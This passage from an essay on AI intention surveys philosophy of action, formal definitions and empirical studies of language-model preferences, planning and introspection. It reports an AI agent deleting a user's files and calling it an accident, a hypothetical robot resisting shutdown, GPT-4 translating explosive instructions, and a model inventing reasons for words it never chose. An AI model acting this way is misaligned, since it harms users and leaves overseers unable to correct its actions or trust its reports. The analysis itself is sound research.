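The three-step account predicts that you will fail to form the intention, even though you would very much prefer to have it. When you form an intention, you evaluate actions, and drinking the toxin compares badly with leaving it alone. The puzzle therefore doesn't break the link between preference and commitment.

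The puzzle is more awkward for Bratman's original justification of planning. If sticking to plans is better in the long run, perhaps you could plan at midnight to drink, and then drink because you stick to your plans. A defender could answer that good planners also reconsider when a plan no longer serves its purpose. Whether you get the money will be settled by morning, and you can foresee at midnight that you will then have every reason to reconsider. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) points out that most discussions of the puzzle concern which intentions are rational, but that it also raises difficult questions about intending itself. The claim that you could intend to drink the toxin, but would be irrational to do so, is different from the claim that no state you could get into at midnight would be that intention.

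### Anscombe's alternative

The accounts so far treat an intention as a state and ask how a person gets into it. Anscombe started from the action. For her, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it and the agent knows what she is doing without observing herself. The question still applies if the answer is "no particular reason", so idle finger-drumming can be intentional. It does not apply if the answer is "I didn't know I was doing that". A man at a pump knows he is pumping without looking at his arm, but he has to listen to find out that the pump is squeaking.

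Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and she used the example of a shopper and a detective to show how it differs from ordinary knowledge. The shopper fills his basket from a list, while the detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Suppose both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his list because he recorded the wrong item, but the shopper should change what is in the basket because his mistake was in what he did. Anscombe thought an intention is like the shopper's list because it sets a standard that the action has to meet.

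Some philosophers who have developed her view hold that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, so no series of inner steps has to come first. A woman who has just stepped off the kerb can already be crossing the road, even if she never reaches the other side. Similarly, we say that she "is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before she has taken any visible step towards it. If deciding to do something is already starting to do it, there is no need for a separate act of commitment.

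This works less well for some intentions. A person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. A walker who intends to take the shortest way home may have taken a wrong turn, and it seems that only the intention in his mind makes the shortest route the one he is aiming at. Someone who intends not to be hit by a car while going home is not on the way to completing any particular action.

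Davidson also doubted that people always know what they are doing intentionally. In his example, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If all ten copies are legible, he made them intentionally, though he did not know he was succeeding. Defenders of Anscombe reply that he did know he was making ten copies, since a person can be making something without being sure of finishing it.

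It is also unclear how anyone could know what they are going to do without evidence. Paul Grice said that if deciding meant coming to believe that one will act, it would be "licensed wishful thinking". One response is that a person who knows how to do something, and whose decisions reliably lead to action, does not need prior evidence that she will do it. But this response is less convincing for someone who intends to post the bills on the way to work and knows that she usually forgets.

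Anscombe's view is strongest for unplanned actions, where the three-step account is weakest, and the reverse is true of plans for the distant future. Anscombe would have objected to using each account only for the cases it suits, because she thought it implausible that "intention" has one meaning when we speak of the future and another when we speak of what someone is doing now.

### What to look for in a machine

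On Davidson's later view, we would look for an overall verdict that leads to an action. If an AI agent writes that archiving some files is safer and that deleting them is quicker, these are prima facie judgements at most. If it then writes that archiving is better, this might express an all-out judgement, but only if the state behind the sentence also helps to produce the command. Davidson would have asked for more, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he held in 1982 that only human beings have beliefs and desires, because having them requires competence with language. Language models now write fluently, so a follower of Davidson would have to say whether this fluency is the competence he meant.

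On Bratman's view, we can learn little about an agent's commitment from a single choice, so we would have to watch it over time. Suppose an agent has decided to repair a database by restoring a backup. Halfway through, a researcher mentions a slightly faster method, and later reveals that the backup is corrupt. An agent with a plan should normally ignore the faster method but reconsider when it learns about the corruption. It should also look for the password it needs to open the backup, and refuse a request to wipe the disk where the backup is stored. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque later built these features of commitment into a formal logic. An agent that kept restoring a corrupt backup would be showing inertia, and one that tried two incompatible repairs at once might just be like the player with two targets. If the plan exists only as text that the wrapper saves, any commitment belongs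 to the whole agent and not to the model alone.

Kavka's puzzle suggests another check. Engineers can easily write "I have decided to restore the backup" into an agent's notes, which is the kind of shortcut the billionaire's contract forbade. The agent may then restore the backup, but if Kavka is right, its disposition to do so is an intention only if it is based on reasons for restoring the backup. A researcher could remove those reasons, for instance by telling the agent that the database was never damaged, and see whether it still plans to restore the backup.

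Following Anscombe, we would ask the agent why it is doing something and then find out where its answer comes from. An agent that reads a log to learn what it did is in the detective's position. Claude told Baude after the event that it had deleted his files "by accident", so its message could have been a report of this kind. A more informative case would be an agent that has announced a change to some page numbers and is about to run a command that deletes the document. If it notices the mismatch and changes the command, it is treating its announcement as the shopper treats his list. If it changes only the announcement, it is behaving like the detective.

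Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that an AI system answering "Why?" could only ever simulate giving reasons. In their view, people learn to give reasons within a community whose members recognise one another as conscious and can challenge what the others say. Their argument assumes that AI systems lack consciousness, which is disputed. It also requires more than the three conditions they take from John Schwenkler's reading of Anscombe: that people know what they are doing, know it without observation, and can explain it without observation. An agent can already drop a plan when a user objects to its reasons. Zhang and Varshney would call that a simulation too, so on their view no improvement in how an agent answers or responds to objections could show that it acts intentionally.

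## Formal definitions of intention for machines

To tell whether an agent is committed to restoring a backup, a researcher needs a rule for when the agent may stop. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) provides one, using a logic with symbols for beliefs, goals, and starting and finishing an action. Its central idea is the persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it can't, as Cano Córdoba explains in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Graz University of Technology, 2025).

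The rule refers to the agent's beliefs, so an agent that hasn't noticed that the backup is corrupt should carry on, and one that wrongly thinks it is corrupt may stop. The result also depends on how one describes the goal. Suppose someone tells the agent that the database was never damaged. If its goal was a working database, it now believes it has one and can stop. If its goal was to restore the backup, it hasn't restored it or found that it can't, so under the rule it would keep working needlessly. Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined goals that depend on a further condition, such as the database being damaged. These goals lapse when the agent no longer believes the condition holds.

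*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a logic in which an intention to act is a goal of having completed the action. An intention to bring about a state of affairs also requires at least an initial plan, and the state may come about only in a way that was part of the agent's goal. Suppose an agent intends to free disk space by deleting temporary files, but its first command crashes the machine and wipes the disk. The space is now free, but the agent did not free it intentionally.

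### Programs that store their intentions

Belief-desire-intention programs put Bratman's ideas into practice by keeping a separate record of each kind of state. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle that such a program repeats. For an agent that looks after a database, it might go like this:

1. **Sensing.** A monitor reports errors in the database.
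2. **Belief revision.** The program checks the report against its existing beliefs and records that the database is damaged.
3. **Option generation.** From its beliefs and current intentions, it generates desires, such as restoring the backup and deleting old backups to save space. Desires are allowed to conflict.
4. **Filtering.** It keeps only what it believes it can achieve, and its intentions have to be consistent. Restoring the backup becomes an intention, so deleting the backup cannot.
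5. **Acting.** It selects a plan, usually a sequence of steps that a programmer wrote in advance, and carries it out.

If a check shows that the backup is corrupt, the program revises its beliefs on the next cycle. A program that follows Cohen and Levesque's rule then drops the intention, because it believes it can't restore the backup.

An engineer can easily find out what such a program intends by reading the record. The label "intention" is not enough to show that the record is one, because a programmer could give any data that label. To tell whether the record functions as an intention, the engineer can check whether the rest of the program excludes options that conflict with it and keeps pursuing it until there is a reason to stop. This behavior comes close to action binding. The program usually does less evaluation, because the programmer has already worked out the plans.

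Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually take intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning. Hybrids are possible. For instance, a language model can keep the beliefs as text while an ordinary program manages the intentions. But if a trained model makes the whole decision, there is no explicit record of its intentions, so researchers have to infer them from how it would act in different circumstances.

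### Aims, means and side effects

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition of intention in 2018. It uses a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and how each depends on the others, so that one can calculate the effects of changing a variable. It also assumes that the agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if fixing that variable in advance would remove its reason for acting as it did. The agent intends a particular value of the variable if its action can produce that value and no other possible result is better.

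Ward and colleagues found two faults in the second part of this definition. Suppose Alice waters her tomatoes before she knows the week's weather. In a dry week they grow a little if she waters them and die if she doesn't, while in a wet week they grow a lot either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that she intends them to grow a lot, because that is the best possible result, although only rain can bring it about. It also implies that she does not intend the modest growth that gave her a reason to water them, because that is not the best possible result.

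Ward and colleagues replace this with a test that compares the agent's action with an alternative. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were certain to get it anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still have set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

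For an action a, an alternative a′ and a set of outcomes Y, the condition is

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with Y as it would be under a]

The left side is the agent's expected utility from its action a. The right side is its expected utility from the alternative if the outcomes in Y were the same as under a. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes meets the condition. Otherwise Y could include what happened to Alice's car as well as the insurance money, and Bob would count as having intended both.

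A recommender system earns 1 point whenever a reader clicks. It can show an alarming article or a neutral one. Readers click the alarming article with probability 0.6, and it upsets half of them. They click the neutral one with probability 0.3, and it upsets nobody. The system shows the alarming article. Did it intend to upset people?

Suppose first that being upset doesn't affect whether readers click, and that the alarming article gets more clicks because of its headline. If we guaranteed that the neutral article also upset half its readers, its click rate would stay at 0.3. The recommender would still choose the alarming article, so upsetting readers is a side effect.

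Now suppose that readers click with probability 0.9 when they are upset and 0.3 when they are not. The alarming article's click probability is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If we guarantee that the neutral article also upsets half its readers, its click probability is 0.6 too. The recommender then has no reason to prefer the alarming article, which shows that it intended to upset people as a means to getting clicks.

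| What we guarantee under the neutral article | Its click rate if upset has no effect on clicks | Its click rate if upset causes clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| As much upset as under the alarming article | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| As many clicks as under the alarming article | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The recommender shows the same article in both cases, with the same overall rates of clicking and upset. Upset readers might click more often in its logs, but this could be because attentive readers are both easier to upset and more likely to click. To tell whether upset is a means or a side effect, one has to know what it causes, or at least what the recommender's model of its readers implies it causes.

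An agent can also have several reasons to act, none of which is enough alone. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The test therefore has to treat several outcomes as guaranteed together. The newsletter that the charity sends her is still a side effect, because guaranteeing it adds nothing to her reasons.

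To handle chance, Ward and colleagues also require the set of circumstances to be as small as possible, so that an outcome doesn't count as intended in circumstances where it would have happened anyway. Suppose that 100 people see the alarming article, that it upsets 50 of them, and that being upset makes some people click but stops nobody from clicking. Of the 50, 15 would have clicked anyway, 30 click only because they are upset, and 5 don't click. Only the 30 gave the recommender a reason to choose the alarming article, so on this definition it intended to upset them and not the other 20. This is odd, because the recommender could not tell these readers apart when it made its choice. If a swindler frightened 50 people to get their money, we would normally say that he intended to frighten all of them, including those who didn't pay.

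The test is consistent with Bratman's view that someone who intends an end must also intend the means they consider necessary. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, acquires beans, works the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. If any of these steps were certain to happen without its help, the robot could leave that step out, so it intends each of them. Resisting shutdown can therefore be intentional even if nobody gave the robot a goal of staying on.

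Ashton's definition classifies the recommender differently. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The agent meets the last condition if it explicitly aims at the result or if some alternative was less likely to cause it, which Ashton calls an implicit aim. The neutral article upsets nobody, so the recommender implicitly aims to upset people when it chooses the alarming one, even if upsetting them doesn't affect clicks.

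Ashton defends the implicit version by arguing that courts infer aims from conduct in this way because they cannot observe a person's thoughts. This is a reasonable way to find evidence of an aim, but as a definition it counts nearly every foreseen and avoidable side effect as an aim. It also undermines Ashton's separate category of oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain if it succeeds. In Ashton's example, someone who plants a bomb on a plane to collect insurance obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. But leaving the bomb at home would have been less likely to kill them, so their deaths also meet the condition for an implicit aim, and the bomber would directly intend them.

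### What the agent has to foresee

The agent must have expected that its action might cause the outcome, even if it thought this unlikely. Ashton cites the case of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he intended to, since otherwise people could attempt long shots without intending the outcome.

Ashton therefore requires an agent to have its own causal model for predicting the results of its actions, as well as plans and preferences about the future. Some learning systems may lack such a model. In the game with the key and the chest, the reward in the chest raised the system's estimate for taking the key, but the system may have learned to take the key without representing that the chest would then open.

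The role of beliefs is clearest in a case that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally. Ward and colleagues explain that in Louis's model of the situation, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so running over the pedestrian does nothing to achieve his aim.

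This explanation works only because of the mistaken identity. Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens because the thought of letting go unnerves him, knows who is on the rope and what will happen if he lets go. If we model the loosening as a decision, the test wrongly counts the other man's fall as intended. To get the right answer, we have to leave the loosening out of his decisions, and the test gives no rule for doing that. We must already have separated what the agent decides from what merely happens to it, which is the problem that deviant causal chains raised.

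### Applying the test to trained systems

Researchers rarely know what a trained system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues offer a second version of the test that depends only on behaviour. It checks whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed. If the agent would, and no smaller change would have the same effect, the outcome was among its reasons for acting as it did. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it benefits.

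They first applied this to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Normally the coin is at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although it had regularly collected the coin in ordinary levels. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. A full test would also have to check combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues considered infeasible.

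They then tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding to the prompt a sentence that made some outcome certain. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin unless they were allergic. Under the behavioural test, this change means GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

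In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to get the user to say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if they had mentioned an apple. When GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". This is what one would expect if GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

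Another trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the explicit mention may have led it to weigh avoiding harm above being helpful.

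The added sentence guaranteed an outcome, but it also showed the model the word "C-4" in English. A control could separate these two effects by naming the explosive without claiming that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused that request, its refusals would not be evidence that it intended to teach anyone. The aspirin trial needs a similar control, because mentioning an ambulance might change the answer for another reason, such as making the emergency seem more real. Ward and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations, and a few conversations cannot establish how reliably the model responds this way.

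The proof also applies only to an agent that always adapts in the best way. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough, because it adjusts to its prompt across many kinds of task. But Everitt and colleagues later found that language models often leave their abilities unused. A model that fails to adapt may have intended the outcome but kept working for it when it could have stopped.

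### A score for intention

Cano Córdoba measures evidence of intention on a scale, using a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. Let P be the probability that the agent will reach some outcome if it behaves as it does. Let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted way of behaving would give. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

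intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

"Agency" here means how much control the agent has over the outcome, not whether it has goals of its own. If a car could make the probability of a collision as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.2, and its actual driving makes it 0.6, its agency is 0.5 and its intention quotient is 0.8. The quotient is strong evidence of intention only if the agency is high, because a car skidding on ice may hit someone whatever the driver does.

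In a simulated case, a car hit a pedestrian on a wet crossing after a parked truck had blocked its view. Over the whole run, the intention quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, too little for a verdict. Cano Córdoba therefore generated similar runs in which the road was less slippery, the truck was gone or the pedestrian was more or less cautious. The method averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the car had more control. It finds evidence of intention if the average agency is at least 0.5 and the quotient is at least 0.75, and evidence against intention if the quotient is at most 0.25. These are the results for three driving programs:

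| How the program drives | Runs examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The scores match what the programs were written to do, with the reckless driver falling between the other two. However, Cano Córdoba wrote the programs to illustrate the method and chose the thresholds, and notes that a proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgements.

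A more basic problem is that the intention quotient measures how far an agent's conduct promotes an outcome, and an agent can promote a side effect as fully as an aim. In the recommender's case, the alarming article gives the highest available probability of upsetting a reader, 0.5, and the neutral one gives the lowest, 0. By showing the alarming article, the recommender gets an intention quotient of 1 for upset and an agency of 0.5, which meets both thresholds. These scores are the same whether or not upset affects clicks.

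The quotient also leaves out beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera confuses the numbers 30 and 80, so that it drives at 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30. The car would show evidence of intentional speeding, but inspecting its internal states might reveal that it was trying to obey the limit.

### Commitment over time

Cano Córdoba also turns the persistent goal into a measurable property. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in a run onwards, its intention quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is still possible and not yet practically certain. As in Cohen and Levesque's rule, the agent may stop once it has succeeded or has no real chance left. But commitment can begin at any point, including the last step. If a run ends with the outcome achieved, the outcome is already certain at that step and the threshold no longer applies, so every such run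 satisfies the definition, however erratic the agent was beforehand. Requiring the quotient to stay high for some minimum time would fix this.

Ward and colleagues say they capture commitment because their agent chooses a policy, which also covers its later decisions. Ashton similarly suggests that an algorithm running on a fixed policy is arguably committed to what it will do. However, a policy only specifies what to do in each situation. An agent could perfectly follow the policy "restore the backup, but switch as soon as anything slightly faster turns up" and hardly be committed to restoring the backup. Ward and colleagues also leave models with more than one decision to future work, so their test cannot follow an intention through a series of separate choices.

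Two agents are each restoring a backup. One has settled on this repair and watches only for serious trouble, while the other compares all the possible repairs again before every command. As long as restoring the backup remains the best option, they issue the same commands and get the same intention quotient. If a slightly faster method became available, their commands might differ, because the second agent would switch. But if switching has disadvantages, the second agent might compare the two methods and stay with the backup. The agents would then differ only in whether they reconsidered the repair, which cannot be determined from their commands.

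## Evidence from language models on evaluation, preference and commitment

Researchers cannot tell from a log of commands whether an agent reconsidered its plan, but they can study a language model in other ways. They can ask it the same question thousands of times without it remembering earlier answers, change one word of the question, or alter the model's internal activity while it writes. Some of these experiments test a model on its own, while others test an agent that has tools and a record of its earlier steps. Results for one may not hold for the other, because an agent can read its record and stick to a decision that a model on its own could not remember.

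### Do models rank outcomes consistently?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 bare models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders, so the result for each pair was a probability.

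Consistent preferences do not form cycles. A model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a book should not prefer the book to the parrot. Tossing a coin for each of the three choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for a single ranking behind the choices. Their method gives every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and assumes that its value on any one occasion varies randomly around the average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

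P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. If both spreads are 1 and the averages are 1 apart, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time. If they are 2 apart, it does so 92% of the time. The larger the model, the better a ranking of this kind predicted choices that had not gone into the calculation.

The ranking also matched some answers outside the forced choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time. They also tended to value a situation more if it was likely to lead to something they ranked highly. This pattern vanished when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities of these outcomes with unrealistic ones, so the models' rankings seem to reflect some knowledge of what leads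 to what. Rankings that reflect such knowledge are closer to evaluation than a memorised list of good and bad things would be.

Later work disputes that there is a single ranking. Random variation around one ranking can produce a few circles, so finding some doesn't rule it out. With three outcomes whose averages are 2, 1 and 0 and whose spreads are all 1, the formula implies a circle about one time in ten. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) therefore tests whether variation around one ranking could explain all the inconsistency, and finds that it can't. The circles remain even when the prompt and the order of the options stay the same. As the title implies, several rankings predict the choices better than one. For example, a model that compares two policies by cost, but compares either of them with a third by fairness, could produce the same circle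 every time without any randomness.

This is a bigger problem for the claim that models have a unified system of values than for the claim that they have preferences. The traveller going to Edinburgh has to prefer the train to the plane, but she can do that without a scale that also ranks unrelated things.

### Four rooms and a questionnaire

A model's stated preferences could have little to do with what it does. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared the two in three Claude models. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, using three wordings a hundred times each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned towards AI and creativity.

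They then ran each model as an agent in a virtual building with four rooms. One room contained letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. After touring the rooms, the agent could move around, read letters or wait. In some sessions, entering a room neither cost nor earned coins. In others, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In the rest, entering the favourite room earned the agent 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned it 20. The table gives the average number of letters the agent read in the favourite and criticism rooms over ten sessions of each kind.

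| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs ten times as much | Criticism room pays ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without coins, the two newer models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, behaved roughly as their answers suggested. When coins were introduced, Opus 4 still read most in its favourite room, even if that room was expensive, though only by a narrow margin if another room paid more. Sonnet 4 chose the rooms that left it with more coins, as did Sonnet 3.7, which had shown no clear favourite without them.

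It is hard to tell how much the coins meant, because they had no other use and an agent gave up nothing by spending them. Sonnet 4 also often failed to understand that one entry fee let it read as many letters as it liked. The wrapper also showed the model its last hundred actions and its impressions of the rooms, and a model that has just written about consciousness may simply be more likely to choose more of the same. Removing this record would separate a lasting preference from the influence of recent activity.

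Sonnet 4 sometimes announced that it would visit a different room and then went on reading where it was, which bears on commitment. Tagliabue and Dung could not tell whether this came from their setup or from the model. The announcement corresponds to the shopper's list in Anscombe's comparison, and the agent neither revised it nor acted on it.

Their second experiment tested whether irrelevant changes to the prompt affect a model's answers. They gave four bare models a questionnaire of 42 statements about purpose, autonomy and similar aspects of wellbeing, adapted from one for people. Each statement went in a separate call, so the model could not look back at its earlier answers to make them agree. In some versions they told the model to add a flower emoji after every word, put an unrelated conversation before the question, or instructed it to dislike cats. These changes generally shifted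 the scores, though they would presumably not alter a person's sense of purpose. The answers still kept some consistency.

If stated preferences are this fragile, it may be better to infer a model's preferences from its choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) did this by having models choose between actions with uncertain results. The preferences inferred from these choices described the models' actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

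### Working for a preferred outcome

A model could rank outcomes consistently without the ranking ever moving it to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for this in seven bare models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back to check them.

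Zhou and Ackerman next had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In each pair of texts, one was written for an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the texts without seeing the outcomes offered. The researchers made other comparisons in the same way to check that the models could do better and that the judges would notice.

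| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks highly | A prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, offering the models a prize they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. They had room to improve, because urging them on produced better work. This fits Everitt and colleagues' finding that models often leave their abilities unused. The models also did not ignore the prize altogether, since a harmful one made their work worse.

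Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices should not be taken as evidence that preferences influence behaviour elsewhere. This is a fair warning, but their test concerns effort, and intention depends more on which action an agent selects. Both prompts asked for the same action, writing an essay. A good translator might choose a client whose profits go to a charity she likes, but she doesn't translate better for that client. Zhou and Ackerman cite 2026 work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations the models recommended and the requests they refused, with mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. Preferences may therefore affect which action a model selects without affecting how much effort it puts in.

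### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The clearest evidence of something like commitment in a bare model comes from poetry. A model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so it could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and its second line ended in "rabbit".

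The researchers found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green", though this didn't rhyme. The activity therefore helped cause both the final word and the words before it.

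The model's choice of "rabbit" has several features of a plan, since the model had more than one candidate available, settled on one, and chose the earlier words to suit it. A program that produces one word at a time can therefore look further ahead. But the plan lasted only a line, and nothing happened in that time to test it the way a cheaper flight or a rail strike would test the traveller's plan. Suppressing "rabbit" removed the plan without giving the model a reason to abandon it, so the experiment showed that the plan had effects but not when the model would reconsider it.

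### Which words does a model treat as its own?

Anscombe's test requires an agent to know what it is doing without having to observe it. A model can always read back its own text, so a correct answer to "Did you mean to write that?" proves little. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way round this. He wrote an out-of-place word into a Claude model's side of a conversation, such as "bread" in reply to a question unrelated to food, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident.

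In another version, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the word appeared. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes gave a reason for it. Inserting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect. The text was identical in both versions, so the model must have been relying partly on its own earlier activity, which the detective with his list could not do.

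But Lindsey had written the word both times, so the model was wrong when it said it had intended it. Its answer depended on whether something corresponding to "bread" had been active, and having bread in mind is different from having decided to say "bread". The model also invented reasons for saying the word. If Kavka is right that an intention rests on reasons for the act, the implanted pattern was not an intention, yet the model described it as one. People also make up explanations for things they did not choose, so the error is not unique to models. Still, a model's statement that it intended something, or that it acted by accident, needs checking against other evidence.

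### Agents that rarely check where they are

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow their own plans. It uses 50 tasks written in ordinary English, ten of them impossible, such as stacking blocks, moving patients between hospital wards and shifting traffic between servers. A hidden formal model of each task determines whether each action is possible and whether the goal can be reached.

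In one condition, a bare model wrote out a complete plan. In the other, an agent acted one step at a time and could look up the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the run. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, solved 31 of the 40 possible tasks as a planner and only 16 as an agent. Acting step by step should not have been harder, because the agent could have written the same complete plan first and then carried it out.

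The agents looked up the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Most failed runs ended in an action that was impossible in the circumstances, such as one whose preconditions the agent had not yet met. Adding a second call to the model to criticise each proposed action didn't help. The critic could not look up the state, and responding to its objections took so many steps that 15% of runs on possible tasks reached the step limit.

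The impossible tasks directly test Cohen and Levesque's rule that an agent should drop a goal once it believes it can't achieve it. Planners and agents together recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly gave up on a possible one once in 1,440. They seem to stay committed without judging sensibly when to stop. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare the agents to a type that earlier researchers called "bold", which carries out its plans without reconsidering them.

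A simpler explanation is that the agents may never have believed their goal was out of reach, and the rule only applies once they do. About nine in ten of the impossible tasks that the agents missed ended because they tried a forbidden action, so they had no further chance to discover that the goal was impossible. They could therefore have failed to keep track of the world. An agent that acknowledged that the only truck was gone but kept planning deliveries by truck would be better evidence of stubborn commitment.

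Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also used older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of both), because the planning methods they were testing were designed for models without training in long reasoning. Today's coding agents mostly run on models that have this training, so the scores are a poor guide to what these agents can do. The study's method would work just as well on the newer models.

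### Are the dispositions stable enough?

These results bear on a question that Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) leave open in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models represent the world, but that beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have these states. If a small change in a prompt makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to describe the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

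One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so the agent that has no interest in chess while writing poetry on Monday is not the one that wants to win at chess on Tuesday. This works quite well for intention, which only has to last as long as the task. A coding agent that sticks to a repair for three hours could intend to finish it even if the next session starts from nothing. The reply is less help when the instability occurs within a session, as when Sonnet 4 announced one room and stayed in another. It also becomes empty if every change of wording creates a new agent, because then no model could count as inconsistent.

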